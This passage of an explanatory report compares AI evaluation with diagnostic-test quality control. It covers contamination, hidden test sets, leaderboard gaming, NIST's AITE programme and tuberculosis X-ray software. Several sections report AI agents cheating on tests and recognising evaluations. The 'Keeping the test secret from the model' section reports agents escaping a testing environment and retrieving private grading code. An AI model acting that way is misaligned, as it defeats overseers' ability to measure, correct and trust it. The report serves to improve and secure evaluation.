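An AI model is also easier to test repeatedly. Every repeat of a malaria test uses up a strip and some blood. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario in its cheating test five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*), and more runs would mainly take computing time. For a task that a model completes half the time, five attempts give a success rate with a standard error of 22 percentage points, and 100 attempts reduce it to five. Repetition can't make up for having too few tasks, though, because even a thousand attempts at one puzzle reveal little about a model's hacking ability in general.

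Checking the runs takes the most work in evaluating an AI model, whereas a line on a diagnostic test strip takes a few seconds to read. Kouremetis's study consisted of 1,518 runs, one for each combination of 22 models, 23 tasks and three sets of instructions, and each run needed an individual audit for cheating.

### Does AI need its own science of measurement?

Metrology is the science of measurement, and several recent papers discuss extending it to AI. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) calls current AI evaluation a "wild-west" of results that nobody can compare. He argues that engineers have powerful tools for calculating risk, but these tools require numbers with known properties. A score of 80% does not show twice the ability of a score of 40%, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, so a formula that multiplies or averages scores may give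 meaningless results. Song and colleagues add that more precise measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins.

A theory could also show when a single score is impossible. Suppose three models compete at three skills:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| Programming | Model B | Model C | Model A |
| Translation | Model C | Model A | Model B |

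Suppose three AI models are tested on three skills. Model A beats B at two of them, B beats C at two, and C beats A at two. No ranking is consistent with all three results. An evaluator could average the scores, but the order would depend on how much weight the evaluator chose to give each skill.

Others doubt that better measurement of models would answer the questions people care about most. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), co-written by five scientists from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, accepts that metrology can estimate how uncertain a score is. But it argues that fixed tests of a model's answers leave out what happens when people use those answers, such as whether their work improves, and it calls for more field testing.

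In Costa's audit, only seven of the 62 models in the selected sample had both a METR time horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training. METR's programme also supplied 73.2% of the quantitative results, so a flaw in its method could affect most of them. Costa recommends a set of different measurements instead of one overall number.

Perrier's proposal is an outline, and he names obstacles that a theory would not remove: AI has many overlapping attributes, it changes, people can observe most of its qualities only indirectly, and its performance depends on context. Judging from the history of diagnostic tests, evaluators may not have to wait for the theory. Ehrlich's standard serum let people measure batches of antitoxin on one scale decades before anyone knew the structure of an antibody.

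### Which differences can better procedure fix?

| Difference from a test kit | What better procedure can fix | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Models and software change often | Results name the exact version, and evaluators retest after changes | Outsiders cannot see an undeclared change to a closed model |
| Tests wear out | New tests overlap with old ones on enough models | The next test may wear out just as fast |
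| A model has many uses | Each verdict covers one stated use | Nobody can list every misuse |
| Models cheat | Evaluators monitor runs and exclude false passes | Some cheating may go undetected |
| "Reasoning" and "safety" have no agreed definition | Evaluators report results on narrow, observable tasks | People will still disagree about what the broad words mean |
| Models can recognise a test | Realistic tasks make recognition harder | Good behaviour in a test may not continue outside it |

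## How can a shared test set stay secret and still be trusted?

Laboratories share some reference material freely and hide the rest, depending on its purpose. Anyone can order an International Standard, and WHO publishes its value because laboratories need it to calibrate their tests. Similarly, CDC (2021) describes how the US health agency and the Clinical Genome Resource set out to publish an expert-chosen list of gene variants to help genetic laboratories check their tests on difficult cases. WHO's malaria panel, by contrast, stayed with the people who ran it. Organisers of proficiency testing hide the right answers only until the deadline.

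Manufacturers could have tuned their kits to the malaria panel, so the question for each AI test is whether developers could exploit advance knowledge in the same way:

| Laboratory material | Who can see it | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | Everyone | A frozen reference model, scoring rules and practice questions |
| Reference panel | The holder | Questions used repeatedly to rank models or support claims about safety |
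| Proficiency sample | Everyone, after the deadline | Stored answers that evaluators grade in a comparison exercise, or an exam written for one occasion |

Anchor questions, which connect one evaluator's results to another's, need the same protection as a panel even though they are used for calibration. If they leaked, newer models would score higher on them and the whole scale would shift.

### Contamination

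Developers can contaminate a model without meaning to. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real faults already repaired in public software. Developers often train models on that software, including the repairs. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, over 15 turns, to find out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced a repair from a snippet of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of the repair when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI, which had created this version of the test in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it.

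OpenAI could compare the models' answers with the known repairs but could not search its competitors' training data. Evaluators usually have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that small changes in wording can affect the result. One common method is to give the model the first part of a question and check whether it can complete the rest.

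This method has a sensitivity and a specificity, like any diagnostic test. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tried it on seven models with 60 competition problems from 2025 and 2026, most or all of which the models could not have seen. The models never completed a problem exactly when given 60% of its words, but they did so 8.6% of the time when given 80%, often because only a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" remained. Showing the models more of each problem therefore lowered the specificity from 100% to about 91%.

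Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody knows exactly which questions a model saw in training. Earlier researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in a popular mathematics test from the first 60% of the words. DeepSeek trained that model further, and the resulting model completed only 2.6%. Anand suggests that the extra training may have removed the ability to recite the problems but not the advantage of having seen them. The comparison doesn't prove this, but it means that a model's failure to complete the problems is weak evidence that it is uncontaminated.

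Different methods can also disagree widely about the same questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) examined 513 questions from MMLU, a public test covering 57 subjects. A search for matching text flagged 13.8% of them, while asking six models to fill in hidden words or answers found signs of memorisation for 72.5%. The text search flagged 66.7% of the philosophy questions, but the sample averaged only nine questions per subject, so that could be six out of nine.

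Even a reliable detector would not reveal how much a model's score had risen. Singh (2026) measured this directly in *LeakScale* by inventing 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no clue to which was right. Singh trained two copies of each of two models, giving each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks. On tasks whose answers they had not seen, the models were right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Seeing the answers raised this by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and type of task.

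The advantage was almost unchanged when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points remained after deeper changes to their structure. A developer that removes exact copies of a test from its training data could still leave in reworded versions that raise the model's score. But evaluators can't just subtract these figures from a real score. Singh repeated the answers many times in training and used tasks that nobody could solve by reasoning, whereas a capable model might have solved many real test questions without having seen the answers.

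Contamination is hard to detect or correct, so evaluators increasingly try to prevent it. Private tests and tests with hidden answers make up 60% of the latest index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, according to EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026).

### Three ways to run a hidden test

A developer can send its model to whoever holds the questions. Manufacturers took part in the malaria programme this way, and a US collection of medical images keeps part of its data for such tests. In an earlier programme on recognising activities in video, NIST invited participants to submit software, ran it on hidden recordings using its own hardware and published the results.

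If the holder of the test set runs the model itself, the questions stay secret, but the developer has to hand over a model that may have cost billions of dollars to build. The holder needs enough computing power to run the model and enough security to protect it. A legal agreement can cover some of the risk. For example, NIST's *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement* provides for a company to transfer either its software or the credentials needed to use it.

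A holder with credentials can send its questions to the developer's computers. This is quick and keeps the model safe, but the developer receives every question. The developer may promise not to store the questions or use them for training, but the holder usually can't check. The holder could include a few questions about invented facts and see whether a later model answers them correctly. That would catch careless training on the questions, but not an employee who read them and wrote similar ones.

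The developer and the holder can also use a secure environment that neither controls alone, built on processors that keep data encrypted even from the computer's owner. Both sides would inspect the software beforehand, and only the agreed results would leave. In theory this gives the best protection, but both sides have to trust the processor's maker, and large models are expensive to run this way. Someone also has to check for cheating and technical faults by reading the transcripts, which contain the questions.

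ARC-AGI, a test made of abstract puzzles with coloured grids, uses separate hidden test sets for commercial models and competition entries. Its second version, released in 2025, has three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. One set is public. The organisers use the second, which they call semi-private, to test commercial models through the companies' interfaces. The third is for a competition in which entrants submit programs that run without internet access. Because the organisers matched the sets for difficulty, a model that does much better on the public puzzles has probably seen them or been tuned to them.

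AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to requests involving 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. The first full version, released in December 2024, had 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden prompts for the official grade. MLCommons grades each system against a reference based on open-weight models, much as a laboratory compares a patient's sample with a standard. Developers can practise on the same kinds of request without seeing the official prompts, though tuning a chatbot to the practice prompts may still improve its grade more than its safety in ordinary use.

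### NIST's hidden tests

In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see. Data providers supply an original dataset and a useful task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST promises to protect both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material.

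NIST's (2026) road map has four phases, growing from very few outside tests and models to hundreds of tests. NIST will choose the early datasets partly for how easy they are to add. It tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows.

The evaluation period began in August with three tests, all of which use images. One concerns quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons. Another asks whether a list of differences in someone's DNA matches an image of the sequencing data. The last uses still frames from scripted videos of possible emergencies. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the first scores, for a single model. Lower scores are better on all three tests, and the last column is calculated here from NIST's formulas:

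| Test | Size | How NIST established the right answers | Score, with 95% range | Score without looking at the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 images | A calculation based on physics, checked by four experts | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) | 0.22 or lower |
| Human genome | 10,000 images | Several sequencing technologies, confirmed by experts | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) | 0.50 |
| Public safety | 3,000 sets of three frames | People watched and labelled the videos | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) | 1.00 |

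The model did worse than guessing on two of the tests. For the quantum dots, it had to give the probabilities that an image showed no dot, one dot or two. NIST (2026) scores the answer by the average squared error, so a model that always gave each possibility a third would score at most 0.22:

[(1 − ⅓)² + (0 − ⅓)² + (0 − ⅓)²] ÷ 3 = 0.22

NIST (2026) scores the genome test by averaging two error rates: how often the model accepts a list that contains a mistake, and how often it rejects a correct one. The model's range lies entirely above 0.50, which is worse than tossing a coin, so reversing all its answers would have improved its score to about 0.44.

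The public safety score is harder to interpret. NIST (2026) counts a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed emergency and assumes that 1% of cases are emergencies. Together these choices give:

score = share of emergencies missed + 1,980 × share of other cases that cause a false alarm

Under the formula as printed, a single false alarm among 3,000 cases would add at least 0.66 to the score, so the model could score 0.069 only if it raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the emergencies. But NIST may have printed the penalties for the two errors the wrong way round, since a missed emergency would normally be the more serious mistake. The multiplier for false alarms would then be about 5 instead of 1,980, and the same score could include some false alarms. Outsiders can spot this problem because NIST published the formula, even though it keeps the images secret.

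These results show little about AI in general. NIST identifies the model only as "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025, and warns against assuming that models will perform similarly on other tasks. According to its *AITE Overview*, NIST will post the results of every system that later participants submit and name the organisation that submitted it, so a company cannot quietly withdraw a bad score.

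### How scores leak information

A hidden test can gradually lose its value even if nobody outside ever sees a question. Suppose a developer makes 100 variants of a model, all of which would get 50% of questions right in the long run. It tests them all on the same 500 hidden questions and announces the best score. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500), or 2.24 percentage points. The best of 100 results from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.51 standard errors above the middle, so the developer can expect to announce 55.6%:

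expected excess = 2.51 × 2.24 = 5.6 points

Testing fewer variants or using more questions reduces the problem:

| Variants tested | Expected excess with 500 questions | Expected excess with 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 27 | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 1.8 points |

These figures assume the variants make mistakes independently. Variants of the same model tend to fail on the same questions, so the real excess would usually be smaller.

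A developer that uses the scores deliberately can do much better. Suppose the 500 questions have yes-or-no answers, and the developer submits 100 sets of random answers. It reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question. The combined answers should be right about 64% of the time, although the developer used no knowledge of the subject. The developer doesn't need to see the questions, because a program can calculate each "random" answer from a question's wording. On new questions, the program would score about 50%.

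*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack of this kind and a defence against it. The leaderboard changes a participant's score only when a new submission beats their previous best by a set margin. If the margin is three points and the best score so far is 60%, submissions that score 58%, 61% and 62% all leave the displayed score at 60%, so the participant can't tell them apart and learns little from them. A submission that scores 64% raises the displayed score, which the leaderboard rounds to hide small differences.

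The Ladder makes it much harder to extract answers step by step, but its mathematical guarantee is weak for small tests. The error the guarantee allows shrinks with the cube root of the number of questions, so halving the error takes eight times as many questions. A variant can also still beat a small margin by luck.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose another defence in *The reusable holdout*. An AI evaluator could apply it by giving developers a public set of questions and keeping a similar set hidden. If a model scores about the same on both, say 72% on the public questions and 70.5% on the hidden ones, the evaluator reports only the 72%, and the developer learns only that the hidden score is close to it. If the scores differ more, say 85% and 70%, the evaluator reports the hidden score with a small random error added. Each report of a hidden score uses up part of a fixed budget,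 and when the budget runs out, the evaluator needs new hidden questions.

The random errors limit how much any single question affects what the developer sees, which makes it difficult to adjust a model to particular questions. The method suits developers who want frequent feedback better than it suits buyers, who might see a score with an error added on purpose. If the public questions are badly contaminated, large gaps will be common and the budget will soon run out.

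The first version of ARC-AGI used the same 100 private puzzles in several competitions. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, estimate that entrants had received about 10,000 scores on those puzzles, and acknowledge the risk that entrants had fitted their programs to them.

### Private tests and published scores

Neither defence helps if a developer can test many variants in private and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that this had happened on Chatbot Arena, then the most influential ranking of AI models. Visitors to its website type a request and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and Arena calculates ratings from the votes. The researchers combined records of about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

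In one month before it released Llama 4, Meta privately tested as many as 27 variants on Arena. Arena did not require developers to publish every variant's score, and its policy of private testing benefited a small group of companies. On a test of 500 questions like the one above, choosing the best of 27 equally good variants would add 4.5 points to the score. The figure for Arena would differ because it uses ratings based on votes, but choosing the best variant inflates those too.

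The companies also received unequal amounts of data. OpenAI took part in about 20.4% of the contests and Google in 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for 29.7%. Each contest can give a developer a real user request, which is useful for training. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers think the model mainly learned to suit Arena, though it might have become more helpful in general. Arena's questions were never secret in the way a reference panel is, so the problem was unequal access more than a leak.

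Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Arena's organisers disputed some of the findings. The recommendations would make sense for any shared test. One is to publish every score permanently, because a reader who can see all 27 scores can allow for luck in the best one. The others are to limit each developer to about three private variants at a time, and to sample and remove every developer's models by the same rules.

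### What outsiders cannot check

Keeping a test set secret hides its mistakes as well as its questions. OpenAI audited 138 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, chosen because one of its models had not solved them consistently. At least six software engineers examined each task, and the audit found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some automatic checks rejected correct solutions for not using a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked for features that were not in the instructions.

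Three experts had reviewed every task before OpenAI released the test. If so many faults remained in a test that anyone could inspect, a hidden test probably has faults too, and only the people with access can find them. OpenAI still recommends privately written tests because contamination had made the public one misleading. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible without inside knowledge.

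A holder can also leave something important out of the test set. WHO's malaria panel lacked parasites without the HRP2 gene for years, but scientists could identify the gap because WHO described the panel's contents. With a secret AI test, outsiders might not know that the questions covered only American law, or that the same few people had written all of them. Outsiders also have to trust that the holder has not shown the questions to a favoured company. Epoch AI hid most of FrontierMath from the public, but OpenAI had access to much of it because OpenAI had funded the work.

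A test's rules can be published while its questions stay secret, and without them outsiders cannot judge whether a pass means much. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that it did not disclose the document or what the tests would measure. The administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Publishing the rules would not contaminate a model's training, though the government may have security reasons to withhold some details.

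AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government, recommends openness by default, with exceptions for hidden questions, dangerous information and ways to defeat safeguards. It suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. When a dataset is too sensitive to publish, the evaluator can still explain how people wrote and checked it, and provide invented examples.

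The evaluators' network also advises publishing part of a test and keeping the rest as a control. Suppose the holder randomly divides 1,000 questions into a public half and a hidden half, and a new model gets 82% of the public questions right and 70% of the hidden ones. The standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so the 12-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. The model has probably trained on the public questions or on similar ones. How much to hide is still an open question, but the network thinks the hidden share has to be large, because developers can use published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training.

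Public samples let outsiders judge the style and difficulty of the questions, if the holder chose the samples at random. Independent auditors can also read hidden questions under a confidentiality agreement. If they examine 60 randomly chosen questions and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the questions are faulty. The auditors would need to be experts whom the holder did not choose, and each extra reader makes a leak slightly more likely.

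Releasing retired questions allows the widest scrutiny. A holder with 500 questions could replace 100 each year and publish the retired ones with their answers and every model's responses. Outsiders could then find wrong answers and recalculate past scores. The main disadvantage is the delay, since a model may be obsolete by the time anyone discovers its score was wrong. The holder must also check that the new questions are as hard as the old ones, as WHO's partners did when they replaced malaria samples.

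A cryptographic commitment can stop the holder of a test set from quietly changing an awkward question before releasing it. Before testing begins, the holder runs the file of questions and answers through a public formula that produces a short code. Nobody can work back from the code to the file, and changing even one letter of the file would produce a different code. The holder publishes the code at once and the file years later, when anyone can run the formula on the file and confirm that it is the original. Adding a long random number to the file stops people from testing guesses about its contents, and a separate code for each question lets the holder release the questions one at a time.

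A commitment proves only that the file has not changed. The answers may still have been wrong from the start, and a company may have seen them. A commitment works best alongside a firm date for publishing the file and an independent audit before then.

### Keeping the test secret from the model

Most of these precautions are aimed at people, but in July 2026 AI agents also looked for information about how they would be scored. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* notes that AITE's launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped a testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, more than to steal the answers. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November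 2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that, in a related incident, five agents had retrieved private grading code from the company's own research computers.

A model can still search for the answers despite an agreement with its developer. The holder therefore needs to keep the answers and grading software on computers the agent cannot reach, and to grade the work only after the agent has stopped running. The holder also has to block or closely monitor the agent's internet access, since an agent that can send messages could send the questions out as well as bring answers in. For tasks that require internet access, the holder can provide a copy of the necessary websites, but this makes the test less realistic, and a capable model may notice.

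## What has shared testing of medical AI achieved so far?

For several years, evaluators have been running hidden tests of competing AI products that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. These programs are about as close as AI comes to a malaria test kit, because each does one job with one kind of input, and a laboratory can check the answer by looking for the bacterium in the patient's sputum. Efforts to test medical AI more broadly have produced much less.

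### Chest X-rays in three countries

Health services missed about 3.1 million of the 10.6 million new cases of tuberculosis in 2022, according to *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024). An X-ray can reveal the disease in people without symptoms, but many of the worst-affected countries have few radiologists, and readers often disagree about the same image.

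The software gives each X-ray a score, usually from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, for how strongly the image suggests tuberculosis. The health service chooses a threshold, and everyone whose X-ray scores above it gets a laboratory test. With a lower threshold, the service finds more of the people who are ill but also tests more healthy people.

Researchers can compare products without choosing a threshold by using a measure called the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect product would score 1. Three comparisons used a common set of images for all the products:

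| Country | People | Products | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh (2021) | 23,954 | 5 | AUC from 0.85 to 0.91 |
| Vietnam (2021) | About 1,000 | 12 | Six products matched an expert reader |
| South Africa (2024) | 774 | 12 | AUC from below 0.80 to 0.90 |

The Stop TB Partnership, an international organisation that funds work on tuberculosis, led the comparison in Bangladesh. It announced in *The results are in* (2021) that all five products had outperformed experienced radiologists.

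For the South African comparison, Qin and colleagues selected X-rays of 258 people with tuberculosis and 516 without it from a national survey. They ran the software on servers the Partnership controlled. The developers saw only four files in advance, which the researchers used to check that the software worked and then left out of the test. The researchers invited 13 companies, of which three declined, and two others asked to join.

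The ground truth came from two laboratory tests on sputum, one that detects the bacterium's genetic material and one that grows the bacterium. The researchers counted a person as having tuberculosis if either test was positive. For about half of the 258 people, only one test was positive, so even this ground truth is less certain than it looks.

Differences in accuracy between products have a large effect on the cost of laboratory testing. Suppose a health service X-rays 9,000 people, of whom 180 have tuberculosis. Lunit, one product in the South African study, correctly cleared 67.7% of people without the disease when set to find about 90% of cases. At those rates, the service would need about 3,010 laboratory tests to find 162 cases. With XrayAME, which cleared only 36.9% at a similar setting, it would need about 5,720 tests to find 159. Real programmes might do somewhat worse with either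 product, because the survey did not include laboratory tests for people who had neither symptoms nor an abnormal X-ray, and some of them may have been ill.

### Thresholds that did not travel

A health service that has chosen a good product still has to set the threshold for a positive result. Some manufacturers recommend the midpoint, 0.5. In South Africa, one product detected 89.1% of cases at that threshold, while two others detected fewer than half.

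Copying a threshold from another country can also go wrong, even with the same version of the same product. Qin and colleagues took the thresholds that had found more than 95% of cases in Vietnam and applied them to the South African X-rays:

| Product | Threshold in Vietnam | Cases found in South Africa at that threshold | Threshold needed to find about 90% in South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| qXR | 0.441 | 83% | 0.18 |
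| InferRead | 0.538 | 76% | 0.26 |
| CAD4TB | 46 | 66% | 3 |

The comparison in Bangladesh had suggested a threshold of 50 for CAD4TB. In South Africa that setting would have missed 36% of cases.

The software had not changed, so the difference must come from the people or the images. In the Vietnamese sample, 72% of people were 55 or older, and fewer than 1% had HIV. In South Africa, at least a quarter of those with tuberculosis also had HIV, and more than half had an abnormal X-ray but no symptoms. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that screening tends to find disease at an earlier stage than clinics see in patients who come because they feel ill, so the same product may need a different threshold. X-ray machines and image quality also vary.

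Results also differed between groups within South Africa. At a threshold of 0.5, qXR correctly cleared 87.3% of healthy people who had never had tuberculosis, but only 37.3% of those who had recovered from it, probably because the disease can leave scars on the lungs. A health service in a place with many tuberculosis survivors could therefore get far more false alarms than it would expect from the overall figure.

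A central evaluator can tell a ministry which products separate sick people from healthy ones, but it can't choose the threshold for flagging someone as possibly sick. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, note that WHO advises programmes to run a short study of their own to set the threshold, and to check it again after a substantial software update. Many AI systems have similar thresholds. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot has to trade missed cases against false alarms.

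### From a recommendation to a list of products

In its first recommendation on the software, WHO (2021) said that health services may use it instead of a human reader for people aged 15 and over, both to screen the public and to decide which patients need further tests. The recommendation was conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

The evidence came from three independent evaluations of the three products that had European certification by January 2020. WHO required that the developers had no access to the images, and it hid the brand names from the experts who made the decision. The evaluators set each product to find 90% of cases and compared its specificity with that of human readers. The results varied too much between places for WHO to combine them into one figure, but the ranges for software and human readers largely overlapped. WHO's experts thought the comparison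 might understate the software's value, since many clinics rely on doctors with less training than the readers in the evaluations.

WHO extended the recommendation to any later product that outside testing showed to be no worse than the original three. This avoided a new review for every product but left buyers to judge whether the outside testing was good enough. That judgment became harder as the market grew to 16 products by May 2024, some in several versions.

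In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their tuberculosis detection software for a common assessment. FIND, a Geneva diagnostics nonprofit, tested the products on its own platform, and WHO's advisers reviewed the results in January 2025. Six products met the standard, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a notice republished by EATG, a European patients' group. WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025) gives separate results for screening in the community and in health facilities. This fits the evidence that performance depends on who is being screened.

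FIND's images come mostly from low- and middle-income countries and have laboratory results attached. The Stop TB Partnership also holds a private archive of 30,957 chest X-rays from four projects it funded, and invites companies to have their products tested on it. Researchers continue to compare products in new places. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (2026) tests seven products on outpatients with a lasting cough in seven countries.

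None of this work fell under WHO's prequalification of in vitro diagnostics, which examine samples taken from the body, such as blood or sputum. The X-ray software examines an image of the body itself, so WHO treats it as a medical device, a category in which it had previously prequalified only devices for male circumcision. According to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*, a pilot for tuberculosis software began in 2026. Before a maker can apply, its product needs a positive policy assessment from the WHO department responsible for tuberculosis.

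The technical requirements took a long time to prepare. WHO's *Request for Proposals* (2022) sought a contractor in July 2022 to write them, and a draft by WHO (2024) appeared in February 2024. Because software changes, the draft requires a company to state the exact version and its release date, list what changed between versions, and explain why any evidence from an older version still applies. WHO can remove a product that stops meeting the requirements. The draft excludes software that only assists a radiologist. It also does not require proof that patients benefit, since WHO considers patient benefit when it writes its treatment and screening guidelines.

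A large buyer, the Stop TB Partnership's Global Drug Facility, also began to preselect suppliers of the software in July 2026, according to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026). Companies have until 31 December to apply. Those that meet the facility's quality requirements can bid for long-term contracts and a place in its catalogue. Donors' purchasing rules gave manufacturers of malaria kits a strong reason to care about WHO's panel, and this arrangement could do the same for makers of X-ray software.

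### The United Nations focus group

In 2018, WHO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, set up the Focus Group on AI for Health. It had a much broader aim, which was to create standard tests for many medical uses of AI. Experts on each use would agree on a task, collect test data that developers could not see, and compare products on a shared assessment platform.

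ITU's *Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (2023) describes the process the group had in mind. Experts would first define what the software is for and which patients it should work on. An assessment platform, ideally run by a trusted third party, would then test it on suitable data. Software that did well would move to trials with patients, and hospitals would keep monitoring it in use. The group considered three kinds of platform: one that runs the software in a closed environment, one that sends it test cases through an online interface, and one that leaves the data stored in different places.

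A central difficulty was finding good test data from different countries, machines and groups of patients. Such data are scarce, and the ITU report warns that adding more data does not always help. A million X-rays from young adults would show little about the elderly. The group recommended deciding beforehand how many cases to collect from each kind of patient, but acknowledged that nobody can plan for a factor they don't know about. It therefore wanted problems found in everyday use to guide the choice of new test cases. WHO's malaria programme did something similar when it added parasites without the HRP2 gene, though only after kits had begun to miss them in patients.

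The report also discusses software that keeps learning after release. Such a product could pass a test and later get worse, and a company might avoid selling it for fear of suddenly losing permission to operate. An automated platform could test each update against the same hidden data, which would make frequent checks affordable.

When the group finished in 2023, it left reports on subjects such as ethics, regulation and data, and early software for an assessment platform, but no permanent testing service. ITU describes the evaluation report as informative, with no mandatory provisions, so companies did not have to submit products and buyers did not have to ask for results. The tuberculosis evaluators had a large practical advantage over the group because earlier screening projects had already paid for thousands of X-rays and the matching laboratory tests.

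In 2023, WHO, ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization (the UN agency for patents and copyright) launched a successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health. It has concentrated on guidance, advice to countries and sharing experience. In 2025, for instance, it published an overview of AI in traditional medicine. This work may help governments write rules, but hospitals cannot use it to determine which of two products is more accurate.

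### Hidden images in the United States

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, which the US National Institutes of Health began to fund in 2020, has a working collection. It started with images from COVID-19 patients and later added other diseases. The centre releases about 80% of its images to researchers and keeps about 20% hidden. It divides them so that both parts have a similar mix of patients, for example by age, sex and race.

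Developers can train their software on the public images, and the centre can test it on the hidden ones. The centre intended companies to use the test results as evidence when they apply to the FDA for permission to sell their products, and FDA scientists have worked with it on evaluation methods. But companies do not have to use the collection and can submit studies based on other data.

Matching the public and hidden images makes it easier to detect software that has memorised the public ones, because such software should do clearly worse on the hidden ones. But if both sets come from the same hospitals, a product could do equally well on each and then fail in a hospital that uses different machines. The tuberculosis thresholds show how large an effect a new setting can have, so a buyer would also want results from hospitals that contributed no public images.

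### Who writes and grades the tests for chatbots?

X-ray software produces a number, but a chatbot that gives medical advice can answer one question in many ways, several of them good, so test writers have to decide what a good answer contains. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors wrote scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. A criterion might give points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. One of OpenAI's models then checked each answer against the criteria.

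Doctors therefore decided what counted as a good answer, but OpenAI, which sells models, designed the test and supplied the grader. Automated graders can be too lenient, as government evaluators found when they compared them with human graders. Evaluators can check for this by having doctors grade some of the same answers, as OpenAI did.

MedHELM, led by researchers at Stanford University, covers a wider range of work. It groups tests by the tasks that medical staff do, using a list that clinicians reviewed. *Measuring What Matters* (Desikan, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The best models have near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but in MedHELM the models scored 0.74 to 0.85 for documentation, 0.61 to 0.76 for help with clinical decisions, and 0.53 to 0.63 for administrative work. Each kind of work has different tests, so the lower scores may partly reflect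 harder questions or stricter scoring. They still show that an exam result is a poor guide to how well a model will handle a hospital's paperwork.

A test of this kind can quickly stop being useful. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project to build an overall index of medical AI, screened 388 candidate tests on criteria including medical relevance, reliability and protection against leaks. Eight passed, and the project ran the same eight models on each. Scores on three of the tests were already close to the maximum. A fourth, HealthBench, was only about 18 months old but no longer separated the models well enough. The project kept the other four tests and added a private one of its own.

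The resulting index includes a newer version of HealthBench, with 525 questions from health professionals, and tests in which a model carries out tasks such as updating patients' records. On a scale of 0 to 100, the 22 models scored between 17.5 and 49.1. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 48.9 each.

The order at the top means little. Each of the five tests counts for 20% of the index, although one has only 22 tasks. Moving from complete failure to complete success on a single one of these tasks would raise a model's index by:

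100 ÷ 22 × 0.2 = 0.9 points

This is more than four times the gap between first and second place. A model's rank also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna ranked eighth in reasoning but twentieth in carrying out tasks, so a hospital should look at the separate scores before the total.

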